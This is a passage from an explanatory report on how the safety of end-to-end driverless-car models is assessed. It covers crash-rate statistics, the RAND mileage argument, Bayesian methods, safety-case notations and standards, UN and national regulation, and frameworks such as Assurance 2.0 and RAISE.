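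Researchers can partly avoid the need for mileage data by using rear-end crashes, a method called quasi-induced exposure. A car that spends more time in traffic gets hit from behind more often, so researchers can use the number of times it is struck as a proxy for the distance it drove. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them, compared with 1.0 for human drivers. The same ratio for rain or darkness would show whether the cars hit others more often in those conditions. Researchers would need many more wet-road crashes than the two in the IIHS study, and the ratio would be misleading if the cars braked so abruptly in rain that others ran into them.

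### No events in $n$ miles

Even if Waymo published its foggy mileage and reported no crashes in it, the true crash rate wouldn't have to be zero. Let $\lambda$ be the true rate per mile. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

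This is the rule of three, and it also gives the limit of one in 6,700 for the imaginary shuttle's 20,000 clean drives.

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US road death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that it was no worse than the lower rate, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death ($3/(1.1 \times 10^{-8})$). For the higher rate, it would need 214 million.

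Driverless Waymos had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles covered by the IIHS study, but that is too few miles to show that they have a lower rate than human drivers. The result is compatible with a rate of up to 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 per 100 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have about a one in three chance of having none in 50 million miles. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

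For a rare condition, $n$ includes only the miles driven in that condition. If half a per cent of 270 million miles were foggy, that is 1.35 million miles. Having no crashes in those miles would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 2.2 per million. This limit is below the average human rate for injury crashes, 3.77, so having no crashes in fog would be useful evidence about injuries in general. But the limit is about ten times the average human rate for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 0.21, so the same record would show very little about those.

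### How a good average can hide a bad condition

A fleet's overall crash rate is the average of its rates in each condition, weighted by the share of miles driven there:

$$\lambda = \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_c.$$

If Waymo's cars had 20 injury crashes per million miles in fog, and fog again made up half a per cent of their miles, fog would add $0.005 \times 20 = 0.1$ to the overall rate. The rate in all other conditions would have to be about 0.57 to give the published overall rate of 0.67. The cars would then be 35 times as likely to crash in fog as elsewhere, but the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without any fog.

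Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are this bad in fog. If they were, they would have had 27 injury crashes in fog in this example, and anyone who sorted the crash reports by weather would probably notice them. The same crash rate would be much harder to find in a condition that made up one mile in 100,000, because the expected number of injury crashes by now would be about 0.05, so there would most likely have been none.

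Withdrawing the cars in storms also affects the comparison with human drivers. Waymo can keep its cars off certain roads in bad weather, as it did after the flood incident, while the human benchmark includes people who drove on them. Suppose human drivers have 3.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in storms, and do 2 per cent of their driving in storms, so that their average is about 3.77. A fleet that stays parked during storms should be compared with 3.6, which would lower its estimated reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers from about 82 to 81 per cent.

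The average therefore changes little in this example, but the crash record no longer contains any evidence about storms. Parking the cars may still be the right decision, and an operator can exclude storms from its operational design domain, but it can't later use the same record to argue that storms are safe to include. It also needs separate evidence for cars already on the road when a storm begins.

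### The RAND argument

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known argument about test mileage in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) restates its figures. Using a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for human drivers, RAND found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it matched them, which follows from the rule of three.

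A car that is safer than human drivers will still sometimes kill someone, so RAND also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was 20 per cent lower than theirs. It would need about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. Chance alone often changes a count of 43 by six or seven, so the difference of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Over 500 million miles, the expected counts would be 5.4 and 4.3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

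Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would fail the test that allows no deaths about 45 per cent of the time, because it would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles.

RAND concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go into service. Waymo's record doesn't refute this, because the company collected most of those miles while already carrying passengers. But the first figure, 275 million miles, now looks more attainable. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026, and at that pace 275 million miles take about 16 months and 5 billion take 25 years. Measuring less severe outcomes takes far less driving, which is why Waymo can already show a clear reduction in injuries. RAND's argument still applies in full to deaths in fog. With fog at half a per cent of all miles, the fleet would have to drive 55 billion miles to collect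 275 million foggy ones.

### Adding what engineers knew before the road test

The RAND calculation uses only miles and deaths, although engineers usually know more about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge as a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible crash rate before the test, and then update it with the results. The answer is also easier to interpret. In the RAND method, 95 per cent confidence means that a fleet whose crash rate was too high would have had such a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time. In the Bayesian method, 95 per cent is the probability that the rate is low enough, given the prior and the test results.

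When the test produces few or no crashes, the estimated crash rate depends largely on the prior. Even priors meant to express ignorance differ. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that a common one, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does. A developer could therefore gain confidence in a low crash rate just by choosing the Jeffreys prior.

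Zhao and colleagues handle this with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent confident the car has reached a certain target rate. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. With no deaths, that prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at the target and the other 10 per cent just above the acceptable rate, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

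Let $\theta$ be the engineers' confidence, $\varepsilon$ the target and $p$ the acceptable rate. The death-free distance needed for a 95 per cent probability that the rate is no higher than $p$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{\ln\big(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p - \varepsilon}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ a hundred times lower. If prior confidence that the car meets the target is 90 per cent, it needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure; if that confidence is only 10 per cent, it needs 476 million. The method can also be much stricter than RAND's once deaths occur. Even with 90 per cent prior confidence, it requires 79 billion miles to show a rate 20 per cent below the human one after 43 deaths.

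This reasoning holds only if the 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Waymo's validation layer may be such a system, if it can detect hazards that the encoder misses. A pure end-to-end model has no such backup, so its developer would have to base the 90 per cent on simulations and recordings, which have not reliably predicted how often a car fails on the road.

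A strong prior also doesn't make up for the shortage of foggy miles. If the acceptable rate in fog is the average human rate for serious or fatal crashes, 0.21 per million miles, the rule of three requires 14 million foggy miles without such a crash. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 3.6 million, given 90 per cent prior confidence that the car meets a target again set a hundred times lower. That is still well above the assumed 1.35 million. The prior confidence would also have to be specific to fog, because good evidence about clear weather doesn't justify it.

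### Whether old miles count after an update

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change while it collects the miles. Waymo's cars do change, and its data page combines crashes from every software release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same version of the software. Under that rule, a company that updates its model every few weeks would never collect enough miles.

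Zhao and colleagues offer a less strict alternative. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above, and engineers have confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse. To support the same claim, the new version must then drive the following distance without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
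| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is surprising because the old version needed only 69 million miles, starting from zero. But engineers were already 90 per cent confident that the old version met a very demanding target. For the new version, the calculation assumes only an 80 per cent chance that it is no worse than the old one. Engineers should include any direct evidence that the new version also meets the target, which would reduce the distance needed.

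The same figures apply when unchanged software moves to a new city or climate. Here $\phi$ is the confidence that the new place is no more dangerous for the car. Miles in Phoenix can therefore count towards a claim about a foggier city, but modest doubt that the car is as safe in the fog can remove most of their value as evidence.

Waymo says it combines its releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Its results have at least been steady. In June 2026, Waymo reported the same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes for the miles through March, which an earlier version of its data page gave as 707 fewer injury crashes. Subtracting those results from the latest ones suggests a reduction of roughly 80 to 86 per cent for the newest miles alone.

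This is good evidence that Waymo's process for testing and releasing software has kept producing safe cars on average, and it supports a fairly high $\phi$ for the next ordinary update. It is weaker evidence for a model with a new architecture or new training, which may fail in different ways, and weaker still for that model in fog. A loss of robustness like the one Fu and colleagues found after reinforcement learning might hardly affect the average crash rate, so a developer would need new fog tests before counting any of the old foggy miles as evidence for the new model.

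## How a safety case for an end-to-end driving model is built

A simulated drive, a track test or a crash rate supports a claim about safety only if an argument connects it to that claim. Engineers usually write this argument in one of two notations, which help a reader find steps such as the inference from a result in simulated rain to a claim about real rain. Several standards specify what the argument should cover, and a UN regulation will probably make safety cases compulsory for automated vehicles in many countries from early 2027. But the leading companies haven't published enough of their safety cases for outsiders to check them.

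### One branch in two notations

The imaginary town lets its ten driverless shuttles drive by day, in dry weather or rain, at up to 40 km/h. The shuttles' safety case needs a branch for the claim that they respond safely to other road users in all permitted weather.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the branch as a tree of goals, which are the claims to support. A strategy describes how engineers divide a goal, a context defines terms or conditions, and a solution refers to evidence.

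- Goal: the shuttle responds safely to other road users throughout its permitted weather.
  - Context: the permitted weather is dry weather or rain of up to 10 mm an hour, by day.
  - Context: "responds safely" means avoiding every collision that a careful driver would avoid, without braking hard for no reason.
  - Strategy: divide the goal by what the degradation detection reports.
    - Goal: while the detection reports no problem, the shuttle responds safely.
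      - Solution: pairs of simulated drives that differ only in the rain or in one irrelevant object.
      - Solution: track tests in real rain, with drops on the lens.
    - Goal: once the detection reports a poor view, the shuttle stops in a safe place without hitting anyone.
      - Solution: track tests that start the fallback at different speeds and distances from other road users.

With the wording above, undetected glare counts against the first lower goal, so engineers have to test for it. If that goal applied only "while the cameras can see well enough", a shuttle driving into glare that its detection had missed would fall under neither lower goal, and both could be met while it hit someone. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA investigated, with their late or missing warnings, fall into this gap.

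The other common notation is claims-argument-evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. The goals in the shuttle's safety case become claims, and the solutions become evidence. Engineers replace the strategy with the rule that the shuttle is safe throughout if it is safe both when the detection reports a poor view and when it doesn't, because one of these is true at every moment.

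In GSN, an engineer can write "divide by what the detection reports" without explaining why the division is complete. CAE makes that explanation harder to leave out. But GSN can also record justifications, so a careful team can express the same argument in either notation.

Neither notation guarantees that the evidence is sound. Loba and colleagues therefore recommend separating the risk argument, which covers how the developer reduces each hazard, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust a particular step. In GSN, engineers can mark a link in the tree and justify it separately. The link from simulated rain to the shuttle's first lower goal would need this justification, because the simulator might leave out drops on the lens.

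Loba and colleagues also distinguish a product argument, about features of the vehicle, from a process argument, about how the company developed and assessed it. Test results in rain belong to the product argument, and the test team's qualifications belong to the process argument. A safety case needs both, but a strong process argument can make it easy to overlook a weak product argument.

### What the standards require

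The standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a camera that stops working. But glare can make a driving model miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from the system's limits rather than from faults. Developers have to identify triggering conditions, the features of a scene that set off hazardous behaviour.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or excluding the scenario from the operational design domain. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

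A test record can give a rough idea of how many causes engineers still don't know. Suppose they have sorted $n$ hazardous reactions by triggering condition, and $n_1$ of those conditions appeared only once. The chance that the next hazardous reaction will have a new cause is then approximately

$$\frac{n_1}{n},$$

which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. For 500 reactions and 40 conditions that appeared once, it is 8 per cent. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble the test driving. It also assumes that engineers identified each cause correctly, which is difficult with an end-to-end model, because a swerve on a wet street could be a reaction to the rain, a reflection or a parked van.

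The other three standards deal more directly with the safety case or with learned components.

| Standard | What it adds | Difficulty for a pure end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, including its treatment of perception and machine learning | The model has no declared list of object types to assess |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A safety lifecycle for AI in road vehicles, covering data quality, data coverage and monitoring in use | Data can cover every listed condition and still contain shortcuts |
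| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | An overall safety framework for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, including the period after release | It treats AI algorithms as software components, but here one component does nearly all the driving |

An assessor using UL 4600 asks whether the categories into which a system sorts objects cover everything relevant in its operational design domain. For a modular shuttle, the assessor can read the detector's list of categories and notice that it has none for a person in a wheelchair. A pure end-to-end model has no such list, whether it handles wheelchairs well or badly, so engineers have to think of wheelchairs themselves and test the whole model in scenes that include them.

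Loba and colleagues point out that UL 4600 also doesn't give developers a process for constructing the safety argument or requirements for its structure. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, developers of end-to-end systems can't easily rely on compliance with standards alone, because such new technology lacks validated standards. A certificate of compliance is therefore useful evidence about a company's methods, but it doesn't show that the company's car can distinguish a pedestrian from a reflection.

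### Where the law requires a safety case

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

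The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties with very different effects. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a vehicle made under the regulation in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. But the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. At least 13 would have to do so, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

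The other countries will accept the first authority's approval, so they rely on how well it examines the safety case. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether authorities that accept an approval from elsewhere would also have to meet the expertise requirements. Britain replied that the requirements apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A developer could therefore seek approval from the least demanding authority, although all of them have to apply the same text.

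The same rules form a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a valid safety case among its requirements. Each country is expected to start bringing the regulation into its own law, but it can decline if it explains why in writing. The June vote therefore placed no direct duty on American developers.

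US federal rules don't require a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and recent federal proposals on automated driving have mostly been voluntary. In 2026, NHTSA withdrew one of these, the AV STEP programme for assessing automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may gain a chapter on safety cases. The comment period ends on 31 July 2027, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has called for mandatory safety management systems, as Holland & Knight (2026) report. These systems govern how a company handles risk, so a company could have one without arguing that a particular car is safe.

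European Union law already requires manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to provide documentation showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. This documentation is effectively a safety case, even if the manufacturer doesn't call it one.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves later regulations to specify what evidence applicants must submit. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, had recommended requiring a safety case, and the government's non-statutory code for trials already calls for one. In 2025, the government aimed to have the full regulatory system in place in the second half of 2027. The supervised launch of Wayve's cars in London doesn't show that a regulator has accepted a safety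 case for driverless use.

China is writing its own mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. According to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), the draft covers the core technical content of the global regulation and adds uniform test scenarios. The draft was awaiting approval in June. Uniform scenarios make cars easier to compare, but a developer that knows the scenarios in advance can train for them.

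None of the UN rules is specific to end-to-end models. Siddartha Khastgir, one of the researchers behind the Warwick framework discussed below, praised this approach as "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). In October 2026, however, Japan proposed that the UN group consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems, citing limited visibility into their decisions and difficulty in reproducing their behaviour and finding the causes of accidents. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the deadline for final draft amendments, so the first approvals will probably happen under the neutral rules.

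Britain has suggested in a paper that authorities might approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier such as Wayve could then go through one audit in place of a full assessment for every model of car. But Britain also warns that the requirements may be hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For an end-to-end model, a different camera position or windscreen also changes the images the network receives, so evidence of how the model handles rain in one car wouldn't automatically apply to another.

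### The Warwick framework and Wayve

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which University of Warwick researchers wrote with a safety engineer at Wayve, applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end system. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 from the CAE notation. It has five kinds of argument step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, for example by turning "safe in rain" into a maximum collision rate at a stated rainfall.
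- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
- Decomposition divides a claim into simpler ones.
- Calculation derives a claim from numbers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or an analysis.

Side claims state what must be true for a step in the argument to hold. Engineers also write defeaters into the case and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

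The Warwick framework starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. This step needs a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. That is a lot to assume for an end-to-end model, which can satisfy a requirement to stop for pedestrians in rain and still swerve away from a reflection that the requirements don't cover.

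The framework then divides the three phases of development into 15 stages. For each stage, engineers argue that the people, tools, methods, materials and surroundings were suitable, and that they measured each one properly. This produces at least 150 smaller cases. The researchers warn that adding doubts could make the diagram massive, so they use spreadsheets to keep it manageable.

The published case study fills in three parts of this structure:

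| Part of the case | Evidence | Check on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used to set the requirements | Requirements documents, change logs and version history | Reviews, audits and a scoring report on the training and test data |
| People who test the system | Résumés of managers, analysts, developers and testers | A check of each person's qualifications and experience |
| Methods used after release | Documented techniques for monitoring, incident analysis and updates | Audits against ISO/TS 5083 and a cybersecurity standard |

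These tables contain no driving test results and no defeaters, although explicit defeaters are one of the main features of Assurance 2.0. The framework counts test results as materials of the testing phase, but the case study doesn't include that part. It therefore doesn't show how the framework would connect results from a drive in heavy rain to a claim about pedestrians.

The published evidence is almost entirely about process. It could increase confidence in Wayve's test results, since a qualified team is more likely to notice a flawed simulator. But a qualified team could pass every audit without testing the model on pedestrians in reflective clothing. The researchers consider their mainly qualitative criteria insufficient for complex evidence and plan to develop numerical ones.

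### RAISE and SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes another attempt at a safety case, this one for SimLingo, the vision-language-action model from the simulated tests. Its method, RAISE, is for models that take instructions from a user. Such a car must refuse a passenger's instruction to reverse when someone is standing behind it, but accept reasonable instructions.

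RAISE begins with a conventional hazard analysis. The researchers list five functions that SimLingo should perform, including processing camera information properly and rejecting dangerous instructions. They combine these with nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection, and work out what could go wrong in each. They also add "safe events", which a conventional analysis would leave out. These describe what should happen when the model accepts a safe instruction. Without them, a car that refused every instruction could appear perfectly safe.

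The results feed into two reusable GSN patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. Yu and colleagues fill in both patterns for SimLingo, under a top goal that the model is sufficiently safe to use. The context limits this goal to the CARLA simulator and to a car that uses a camera as its sensor.

Camera processing is also a goal in the case, but the paper doesn't develop it in the same way. It explains that the goal comes from SimLingo's list of functions and that the camera is essential to driving in the simulator. It describes no test, measurement or analysis showing that SimLingo processes camera images correctly, in clear weather or in rain. The nine situations are all manoeuvres, so none varies the weather, the light or the objects beside the road. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception to future work.

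This is a serious gap, because the decision to accept an instruction also depends on the camera. If SimLingo fails to detect the person behind the car, it may accept the instruction to reverse even if it interprets the instruction correctly. The argument about instructions therefore depends on the argument about perception. SimLingo hit pedestrians in Fail2Drive, which also runs in CARLA, so the missing evidence could well be unfavourable.

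RAISE is still a useful start on a hazard that older safety cases didn't have to consider. The patterns show what evidence a developer would need next. For each situation, the developer could give the model the same instruction with and without a hazard in view, in several kinds of weather, and count how often the answer and the car's movement are both right.

### What companies publish

Waymo, Aurora, Wayve and Nvidia have all described how they argue for safety, but in very different forms.

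| Company | What it has published about the argument | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its general method for building a safety case and deciding whether the remaining risk is reasonable | Crash counts and mileage, but not the full case |
| Aurora | A tree of claims similar to GSN | The structure, but no evidence for the claims |
| Wayve | Three example parts in the Warwick framework | The kinds of document it would use, but not their contents |
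| Nvidia | A design in which a conventional safety system runs beside an end-to-end model | The general design, but not a full case for a particular car |

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, has published the clearest structure for a safety case. Its top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It supports this with claims that the vehicle drives proficiently, copes with faults, resists misuse and keeps improving, and that the company is trustworthy. Loba and colleagues note that Aurora wrote this version for outsiders and attached no evidence to the claims. Readers can therefore check whether a claim is missing, such as one about spray from other trucks, but can't tell whether the tests behind the claims are weak.

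*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) explains Waymo's approach in general terms, including how the company looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and daily operation. Waymo has not released the complete argument. Outsiders can check its overall crash record, but they can't check Aurora's from its tree or Wayve's from its examples. Waymo's record provides little evidence about safety in fog, so the unpublished part of its case matters most for rare weather.

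Companies have understandable reasons for keeping the details private. A full safety case can run to thousands of pages, and it may reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. A regulator can examine it confidentially, but the public then has to trust the regulator's judgement. Companies could publish more without revealing much sensitive information. For example, they could list the defeaters they considered for rain and glare and the kind of test they used to answer each one.

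### Whether engineers can assure a model they can't inspect

Lee and colleagues explain why large AI models are hard to fit into traditional safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers design a system to a precise specification and trace its safety back to components they understand. AI developers, by contrast, train a model on data and discover many of its abilities and failures afterwards. Japan has similar concerns about end-to-end driving.

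If a car saves the exact sensor data and software version, engineers can usually replay a decision closely enough to study it, so better recording would solve much of the problem of reproducing behaviour. The difficulty of finding the cause is a stronger concern, because a replay shows what the network did but not why. Modular systems share some of this difficulty, since their detectors are also neural networks that nobody can fully explain, but engineers can at least tell which part failed.

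Supporters of system-level testing argue that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, so engineers should measure it at that level. This is close to Kendall's behavioural safety case. Driving tests for people also judge how they drive, without examining how their brains work. But an examiner can assume that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat. The Fail2Drive results show that such assumptions can fail for driving models, so these models need far more tests.

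Suppose engineers want to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the shuttle hits someone in fewer than one in a million encounters. They need 3 million simulated encounters without a collision, or 6 billion if each of the 2,000 combinations of weather and traffic needs its own evidence. A company with enough computers could run that many short drives. The results would be very good evidence about how the shuttle performs in the simulator, but their relevance to real roads would depend on how closely simulated rain, glare and pedestrians match real ones. System-level testing can therefore support a strong claim only if the company also has extensive evidence from real roads and tracks.

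Engineers can also check a model's auxiliary outputs, such as the boxes it draws around pedestrians. A correct box doesn't prove that the planned path is safe, but the car can brake if the path crosses a pedestrian's box, whatever the reason for the plan. This wouldn't help with a pedestrian whom the shared encoder has missed, because there would be no box.

An independent checker aims to solve that problem with its own sensors and its own software. Let $M$ be the event that the model plans a path that would hit someone, and $C$ the event that the checker fails to stop it. The probability of a collision is then

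$$P(M)\,P(C \mid M).$$

If the model makes a dangerous plan in one of 10,000 encounters and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those plans, the collision rate is one in 10 million encounters. But the checker's miss rate has to be measured in scenes where the model has already failed. If glare blinds both systems and the checker misses half of the dangerous plans, the collision rate is one in 20,000 encounters.

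$P(C \mid M)$ is hard to measure. Engineers could give the checker 3,000 invented dangerous paths in clear weather, and a perfect score would show that it misses at most about one in 1,000 of them. But those scenes wouldn't contain the glare that made the model fail. Collecting 3,000 of the model's real failures would take about 30 million encounters, as many as engineers would need to test the complete car directly. They can save much of this effort by focusing on conditions in which the model often fails, or by giving the checker a sensor that glare doesn't affect.

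The checker only has to decide whether a path is dangerous in the next few seconds. This is an easier task than the driving model's, so the checker is better suited to conventional verification. Nvidia's design for Mercedes-Benz, presented in January 2026, follows this idea. Waymo's validation layer does too, to the extent that it can detect hazards without the encoder.

One objection to this approach is that a checker able to recognise every hazard would need the perception system that end-to-end developers wanted to avoid. The checker might also veto a good decision, such as crossing a lane marking to pass a flooded section. Many errors don't involve a collision in the next few seconds. For example, a checker that looks only for obstacles would have let Waymo's cars drive between cones into an empty closed lane.

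For a car that drives without a supervisor, the case for an independent checker is still the strongest of the three, at least for collisions with people and vehicles. Engineers can test the checker separately, and it doesn't share all the model's weaknesses. System-level tests are still needed to measure how the checker and the model work together, while auxiliary outputs are more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. A company could use test results to argue that its model doesn't need a checker, but none of the companies in the table above has published enough results to support that argument.

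### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this criticism of safety cases for years. The standard example is a British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the team preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

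The Warwick researchers, drawing on Leveson's work, add that GSN emphasises the structure of an argument more than the quality of its content. Teams sometimes use it to document decisions they have already made. A neat tree can make this worse, because a reader who sees a solution under every goal may not ask how good each one is.

In RAISE's published procedure, an engineer goes through the lowest goals in the tree, looks for a suitable solution to each in the system's documents and attaches it. Safety analysts can refine the patterns if they notice shortcomings, but the procedure has no separate step for seeking evidence against a goal. An engineer following it for SimLingo's camera goal could therefore attach a good average driving score without checking for evidence that the goal isn't met.

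Assurance 2.0 is partly a reply to this criticism. Engineers are meant to look for reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and try to eliminate them. The aim is a case so well examined that no credible new information would change the conclusion. For the shuttle, an engineer would have to write down "drops on the lens may hide a pedestrian" before looking for evidence, and this defeater would stay visible in the case until someone answered it.

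Writing down defeaters is better than leaving no room for objections, but it doesn't remove confirmation bias, because the team that wants to release the car still chooses which defeaters to record and decides when it has answered them. The Warwick researchers list both confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among Assurance 2.0's remaining limitations. Assurance 2.0 also aims for near-final confidence, which doesn't suit a model that the company retrains every few weeks.

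Outside reviewers can help, especially if their pay and careers don't depend on the release date. Loba and colleagues list independent reviews and defeaters among the methods a developer should document in a separate argument about whether the case is sound. Yu and colleagues note that researchers have also used language models to suggest defeaters. These models could quickly list many unusual objects and weather conditions that an engineer might forget, though someone still has to decide which ones are worth testing.

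## How a failed test changes the safety case

A failed test gives engineers an observed defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the safety case, rather than a hypothetical one. They have to estimate how often the same failure would hurt someone on the road, and then either fix the car or reduce what the safety case claims for it.

### Turning a failure into a crash rate

Suppose engineers test one of the town's driverless shuttles on a closed track late in the afternoon. The shuttle drives towards the low sun, a dummy steps out, and in 2 of 100 runs the shuttle brakes too late. One such run is enough to disprove the claim that it responds safely to other road users throughout its permitted weather, which includes sunny days. How much this matters depends on how often the shuttles meet pedestrians in low sun. The expected number of harmful crashes per mile is

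$$R = \sum_c w_c\, e_c\, f_c\, h_c,$$

where the sum covers every condition $c$ in which the shuttle drives. The table explains the four terms and gives invented values for low sun.

| Term | Low sun (invented) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $w$, share of all miles | 0.01 | Fleet logs and the position of the sun |
| $e$, dangerous encounters per mile | 0.001 | Fleet recordings |
| $f$, chance that the shuttle fails in an encounter | 0.02 | Track tests, or a simulator that engineers have checked against them |
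| $h$, chance that a failure causes harm | 0.1 | Crash and near-miss records, partly simulation |

The product is $2 \times 10^{-8}$ harmful crashes per mile, or 2 per 100 million miles. Ten shuttles that each drive 100 miles a day would have one such crash about every 137 years. A fleet like Waymo's, which recently added 50 million miles in three months, would have one every three months. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If most of the low-sun crashes were fatal, this condition alone would nearly match the human rate for all conditions.

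The estimate is also uncertain. With two failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That would mean about 6 harmful crashes per 100 million miles, even if the other three numbers were exact.

The operator could add a monitor, a separate function that detects an imminent failure and stops the shuttle. If the monitor prevents harm in 80 per cent of failures, 0.4 harmful crashes per 100 million miles remain. But if that figure comes from the monitor catching 40 failures in 50 tests, the true share could be as low as about 68 per cent, which would leave about 0.6 harmful crashes.

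### What a simulator can supply

A simulator can't provide $w$ or $e$, because its users choose how often low sun and careless pedestrians appear. Simulation is most useful for $f$, since engineers can run thousands of encounters overnight. It can help with $h$ by calculating impact speeds, but whether a pedestrian jumps back in time depends on how real people behave. SimLingo's safety case, for example, assumes that the simulated vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

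Before using a simulated failure rate, engineers need to repeat the same runs on the track and in the simulator and compare them one by one. Suppose the shuttle fails ten track runs, and the simulator reproduces six of those failures and adds none of its own. A simulated failure rate of 2 per cent then suggests a real one of about $0.02/0.6$, or 3.3 per cent. But with only ten failures to compare, the true share of real failures that the simulator reproduces could be as low as 30 per cent, which would make the real failure rate about 6.7 per cent. More simulated drives wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of real failures.

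The comparison between simulated and real tests also has to include the condition being assessed. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' study, the Passat finished its route with synthetic raindrops but failed every time with real ones. A simulator that predicts dry braking distances perfectly could still be useless for predicting the effect of water on the lens.

### SimLingo's failures as defeaters

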